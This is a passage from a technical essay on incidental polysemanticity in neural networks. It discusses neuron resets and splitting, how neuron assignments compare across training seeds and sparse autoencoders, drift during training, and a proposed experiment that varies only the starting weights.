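Such a targeted reset would temporarily remove a feature that the network represents correctly. The aeroplane output would be wrong until the new weights had grown. Splitting is safer in this respect because the small noise it adds changes the outputs only slightly.

Sokar and colleagues reset the same number of neurons under three rules. Resetting dormant neurons helped, but resetting random neurons or the most active ones made performance collapse. In the L1 model, the most active neurons would include the shared ones.

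*Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) proves that reset rules based on a neuron's utility, which are designed to spare useful neurons, can wrongly reset neurons much more often than an optimal rule would. According to *FIRE*, cautious resets fail to restore plasticity, while aggressive ones erase useful knowledge. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect resets to make networks forget earlier tasks faster, because resets remove whatever the current task doesn't use. This problem didn't arise in their transformer experiment because the network kept training on all the old classes.

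### Finding the shared neurons

In the L1 model, shared neurons are easy to find after training but harder to find while neurons are still competing for features, because most neurons then have nonzero weights for many features. In a real network, researchers usually don't know the features in advance, so they have to infer them from the inputs that activate a neuron.

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this for trained vision models. For each neuron, they collect the image regions that activate it most strongly. They calculate how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to each activation by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by the connecting weight. Regions showing dogs and violins should depend on different earlier neurons, so their contributions form separate clusters. An algorithm finds the clusters without labels or a preset number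 of clusters.

DUNE then replaces the neuron with one subunit per cluster. If an earlier neuron contributes mainly to one cluster, its weight goes to that cluster's subunit. Otherwise, the subunits share the weight. The subunits' weights and biases add up to the original ones, so the sum of their outputs equals the neuron's original total.

Unlike the reset experiments, this study measured monosemanticity directly. In the vision model DINOv2, the similarity score for the inputs that most activated each neuron rose from 36.2 to 64.9. The score for how well a single concept predicted a neuron's activation over the whole test set rose from 10.5 to 34.1. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%, but fell by up to seven percentage points with other methods, including sparse autoencoders. DUNE ranked second of twelve methods when vision-language models rated the coherence of the units. The top-ranked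 method reproduced the original activations much less accurately.

These results show that grouping a neuron's inputs by their contributions can separate its concepts without random noise or further training. In the L1 model, dogs and aeroplanes are different inputs, so this split would send each to its own subunit in a single round. But DUNE adds the subunits together before the activation function, so they are not ordinary neurons, and applying a ReLU to each one separately would change the result. If two subunits have outputs of 1 and −0.5, the ReLU of their sum is 0.5, but the sum of their ReLUs is 1. A network that continued training with the subunits as separate neurons would therefore start from a different function.

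DUNE also processes each neuron separately, so subunits of different neurons may represent the same concept. Bağcı and colleagues applied it only to trained networks. Using it to guide splits during training would require repeating the collection and clustering while the features were still changing.

Even a complete list of the concepts that neurons respond to would not show which features share a neuron by accident. Shi and colleagues point out that such a list does not establish how many features a layer represents or how their directions are arranged. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the trained network is enough to distinguish accidental sharing from sharing caused by a shortage of neurons, or whether one also needs a record of its training.

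In the L1 model, one could avoid the search by splitting every neuron in use. Splitting a neuron with one feature would do no harm, because the feature would move to one copy and leave the other empty. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, about 252 neurons are in use, so there are more than enough unused neurons to hold the copies. Each round would halve the expected number of shared neurons, but would require another race lasting several times $1/\lambda$.

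## Whether large trained networks show the same effect

Splitting or resetting neurons is worthwhile only if accidental sharing is common in the networks people use. The original experiments, in *Incidental polysemanticity*, don't settle this because they used a toy model. For large language models, most of the evidence comes from comparing networks trained from different seeds and from following one network through training.

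### What a comparison between seeds can show

Suppose neuron 3 represents dogs and aeroplanes in one run, and neuron 8 represents both in another. We would expect the neuron number to differ because of permutation symmetry alone, and the same two features still share a neuron. If the second run instead pairs dogs with violins and aeroplanes with trees, different features share a neuron, and only differences of this kind are relevant to collisions.

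Even then, the sharing may have been unavoidable. If a layer has half as many neurons as features, every neuron may have to hold two features, but chance can still decide which two. Pairs that differ between runs therefore show that something about the run selects them, but not that the layer had enough neurons to give each feature its own. Pairs that are the same in every run suggest that the data or the architecture brings those features together, because independent random starts would rarely produce the same pairs.

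### Neurons that recur across language models

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other models whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they found after randomly rotating the other model's layers, which removes what is specific to individual neurons. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

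Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium, about 1.3%, counted as universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and reached 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally responded very strongly, as one would expect of monosemantic neurons. The inputs to the other neurons were nearly normally distributed.

More than 95% of neurons therefore have no close counterpart, but they may still have a lot in common with their best matches. Suppose a neuron responds equally to dogs and aeroplanes, and its best match in another model responds equally to dogs and violins. If the three features are equally common and independent, the two neurons have a correlation of 0.5. Subtracting any positive baseline puts them below the threshold, so a neuron can fail when only one of its two features differs. The count therefore doesn't show whether neurons differ in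 this way or the two models divide up their features completely differently.

Many universal neurons also had near duplicates in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the duplicates might respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, or that they might make partly independent errors, which the model averages. Both explanations fit their finding that very few neurons had nearly identical weights. If the first is right, accidental sharing of neurons may mostly involve rare features, which have little effect on a correlation over all tokens.

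In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison for GPT-2 Small at three points in training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. This shows some stability, but only among the few neurons that models have in common, and only after the first quarter of training. The researchers also didn't check whether neurons that stayed universal still responded to the same features.

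*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger set of runs from the Pythia family, with nine newly trained models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and about 7,000 checkpoints. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, although individual answers differed. On two multiple-choice tests, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Simple classifiers could extract linguistic information, such as parts of speech, about equally well from every seed's activations.

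These results concern behaviour and whole layers, and a layer can carry the same information however its features are divided among neurons. The main runs also changed the starting weights and the composition of the training batches together, so they can't separate their effects.

### Sparse autoencoders that differ only in their seed

Researchers have isolated the effect of the starting weights more cleanly in sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 units each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both received the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Because the order of the units is arbitrary (permutation symmetry), an algorithm then paired each unit with one unit in the other autoencoder, maximising the total similarity across pairs.

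Paulo and Belrose counted a unit as shared if its incoming and outgoing weights both matched those of the same unit in another autoencoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of units were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the units in a given autoencoder appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared units had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

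So the starting weights strongly influence which units a large autoencoder learns. But the language model was the same throughout, so this doesn't show that giving it different starting weights would have changed which features share its neurons. The differences between autoencoders also aren't necessarily collisions, because one autoencoder may lack a unit for a feature the other represents, or the two may divide up the same features differently.

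Some evidence supports the latter. Gerasimov and colleagues found that units which vary with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds, as summarised in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). This resembles the rotated features discussed at the beginning.

How autoencoders are trained also affects how much two runs overlap. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap after longer training, and more with an L1 penalty than with TopK. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching units rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although even the smallest amount of data gave fairly good reconstructions. A low match between two runs can therefore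 be partly due to too little training data, even when both runs reconstruct well.

### Following neurons through training

If early training fixes which neuron represents a feature, the neurons should stop changing roles at some point. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues, *From Tokens to Semantics*, for tracking how polysemanticity emerges in language models. It gives none of that paper's results, and no copy seems to be publicly available, so the citation can't count as evidence either way. The entry for Wu and colleagues may also be inaccurate, since the same reference list names the wrong co-authors for Lecomte and colleagues' work.

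Other studies track when features form, but not which neurons carry them. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) found that most features begin to form around a particular point in training and that more complex ones appear later. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) similarly found that, in a model trained on English and Japanese, features for single tokens became more common before features for broader concepts did. Late-forming features complicate the idea of a race that begins with the starting weights, because training has already changed the neurons by the time these features begin to form.

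*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) tracked which neurons in the language model OpenCoder-1.5B responded to 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword that starts a loop. At each of 35 checkpoints, between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens of training, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to each element relative to the same word in another role, such as inside a comment.

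The sets kept changing throughout training. Sixteen of the elements create positions where the grammar largely determines what comes next, and the loss at most of these positions had stopped falling after 4% of training. Only 14% of the neurons in these elements' sets at that stage were still in them at the end. Two random sets would share 5% of their neurons, while two measurements at the same checkpoint shared about 84%. At the end of training, removing an element's current neurons increased the loss clearly more than removing random ones, but removing its earlier neurons did not.

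This is strong evidence against permanent early assignment in this model, at least for such broad sets of neurons. But it comes from a single run with a constant learning rate. In a side branch where the learning rate fell, as it usually does towards the end of training, the neurons changed more slowly for all 169 elements, though the mix of training data changed at the same time. The first checkpoint also came after 4 billion tokens, so the study didn't cover the period when a starting advantage should matter most.

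The starting weights could still have a weaker, lasting influence. Of the neurons that left an element's set, 57% later returned, while 17% of similar neurons outside the set joined it. Each element therefore seems to have a stable pool of suitable neurons, even though the neurons in its set change. The study doesn't show what determines the pool.

Wilam also found that the overlap between the sets of different elements fell for 11,402 of the 14,196 pairs and rose for 1,868. Each set always contains 5% of the neurons, so the average neuron belongs to about 8.5 of the 169 sets at every checkpoint. The general fall in overlap therefore means that the memberships became more evenly spread over the neurons, not that neurons became monosemantic. It also shows that sharing can decline long after the model has learned the relevant grammar, whereas a benign collision in the L1 model is permanent.

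Assignments look more stable in smaller groups of neurons. Yao and colleagues, according to Wilam, studied how Pythia-410M makes verbs agree with their subjects across ten seeds. The number of neurons involved fell from 555 to a few dozen, and most of those then kept their role. How stable an assignment appears thus depends partly on whether one follows a few essential neurons or thousands that respond to some degree.

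None of these studies predicts a neuron's final feature from its starting weights. Researchers could use rewinding to find out when an assignment becomes fixed. They would train several copies of an early checkpoint on differently ordered data and compare the results. If the copies ended up with the same features on the same neurons, the assignments were already fixed at that checkpoint. If not, researchers would repeat the test with later checkpoints until the copies matched.

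Suitable runs already exist for rewinding to the start of training. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection includes three versions of Pythia-160M that have the same starting weights as the original but a different data order, so neuron 3 in one model can be compared directly with neuron 3 in another. Each layer has 3,072 neurons. If the starting weights had no lasting influence, a neuron's best match in the same layer of another run would have the same number in only about one in 3,072 cases.

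### Shared words that look like shared concepts

Polysemantic neurons are difficult to count because a neuron that appears to combine two unrelated concepts, such as lenders and riversides, may simply respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa tested how often this happens, using 407 English words that each have at least two clearly different meanings. They compared activations for sentence pairs in all four combinations of same or different word and same or different meaning.

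If $M$ is the average overlap between the activations for a kind of pair, the lexical contribution ratio is

$$R_{\text{lex}}=\frac{M_{\text{word only}}-M_{\text{meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}}-M_{\text{neither}}} ,$$

where the subscripts state what the two sentences have in common. The ratio is positive when a common word produces more overlap than a common meaning. This was the case in all nine models tested, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so later layers distinguished the meanings better.

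For neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them contained the same word. This figure applies only to test sentences with ambiguous words, so it doesn't mean that 57% of polysemantic neurons are false alarms. A deliberately cautious correction reclassified only 6.5% of flagged neurons in the middle of GPT-2 and 10.4% on average across its layers. In sparse autoencoders, between 18% and 36% of active units also failed to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, and quadrupling the number of units barely changed this.

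Ambiguous words would also distort a comparison between seeds. A neuron for the word "bank" would respond to it in text about both finance and rivers in every run, because the word has both meanings in the training data. Counting this as two features sharing a neuron would make sharing look more consistent across seeds, and so less accidental, than it is.

Removing these cases doesn't reveal what caused the rest. Ait Hou and Hwa present the rest as genuine superposition, but they acknowledge elsewhere that features can share a neuron even when neurons aren't scarce, so some of it could be incidental. Shi and colleagues use a definition of superposition that doesn't count rotated features as overlapping, but applying it requires knowing the features. Autoencoders only estimate them, and Shi and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random start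 scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests. A list of plausible features is therefore not enough to establish which features share a neuron.

### How much sharing is accidental

Whether large trained networks show the same effect depends mainly on how many features there are per neuron. Suppose a layer has to represent 1,000 features and each neuron can hold up to two, as in the L1 model. If the layer has fewer than 1,000 neurons, some must hold two features. The table compares the minimum number of such neurons with the number expected if the features fill the available places at random.

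| Neurons | Minimum number of shared neurons | Expected number with random places | Accidental excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 750 | 250 | 333 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 125 | 125 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 62 | 62 |

In layers with at least 1,000 neurons, all the sharing is accidental. Nobody knows where the layers of large language models fall on this scale, and their neurons may hold many more than two features.

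The case for a large accidental share rests partly on this arithmetic, in which the excess is largest when a layer has about as many neurons as features. The small number of universal neurons is consistent with such random mixing, as is the possibility that near duplicates share with different rare features. Jermyn and colleagues also found that networks with 512 features can reach nearly the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons.

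The share may be small, partly because language models probably have more features than neurons. They also don't normally have the L1 penalty on activations that makes collisions permanent in the toy model, and neurons in Wilam's study kept changing roles throughout training, so an initial collision would be less likely to have lasting effects.

Some sharing also recurs in models that have no starting weights in common. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features that are unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other. Some of these interference patterns appeared in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, and interventions based on them also worked on other models. Gong and colleagues concluded that superposition in language models is not random. Random starting weights can't explain patterns that recur across models, but these patterns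 may account for only part of all sharing. Two features can also interfere without sharing any particular neuron.

The second case seems somewhat stronger for very large models, but it rests mainly on the likely number of features and gives no estimate of how much neuron sharing is accidental. It also leaves open how far the starting weights determine which features share a neuron.

### A test that varies only the starting weights

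A more decisive experiment would train language models on the same data in the same order and change only the starting weights between runs. It would repeat this at several hidden-layer widths, with perhaps ten runs at each, and keep the rest of the architecture the same.

The researchers would need a fixed list of features, chosen without reference to any model's neurons. Each feature should have examples with many different words, so that a neuron that responds to a single word isn't counted as representing two features. In every run, they would record which pairs of features strongly activate the same neuron, and check that changing the neuron affects the model's behaviour on both.

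The first measurement is how often the same pairs of features share a neuron in different runs. A list of 1,000 features contains 499,500 possible pairs. If 500 pairs share a neuron in each run and chance alone selects them, two runs will have about 0.5 pairs in common on average. If they have 250 in common, about half of the pairs in each run result from something that doesn't depend on the starting weights, such as the data.

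The number of shared neurons at a single width is less informative. In the L1 model with 256 features and 256 neurons, random assignment gives about 64 shared neurons in every run, with a standard deviation of about 4, so similar totals across seeds would not show that the sharing is necessary. Large differences between runs with the same loss would be more informative, because they would show that the runs with more sharing did not need all of it.

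Comparing the different widths would help separate accidental from necessary sharing. Sharing caused by a shortage of neurons should largely disappear once the layer has enough of them, while sharing caused by collisions should decline gradually, halving with each doubling of the width if the L1 model is right. Wider models may also learn additional features. The fixed list keeps these from inflating the count of pairs, but they could still make the shortage persist at greater widths.

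Neurons can change roles late in training, so the researchers would also have to compare nearby checkpoints within each run. If a single model's pairs change considerably over a few thousand steps, this drift accounts for some of the difference between seeds.

EleutherAI's collection would allow a first version of the test, because it contains three runs of Pythia-160M that differ from the original in data order and three that differ only in starting weights. If the same pairs of features share neurons across the runs with the same starting weights but not across the runs with the same data order, the starting weights determine which features share neurons. If the pairs recur in both groups, they probably result from the content of the data or the architecture. If they recur in neither, small differences during training affect the pairing too much for the starting weights alone to determine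 it. All seven models have the same width, so measuring how sharing changes with the number of neurons would require new training runs.
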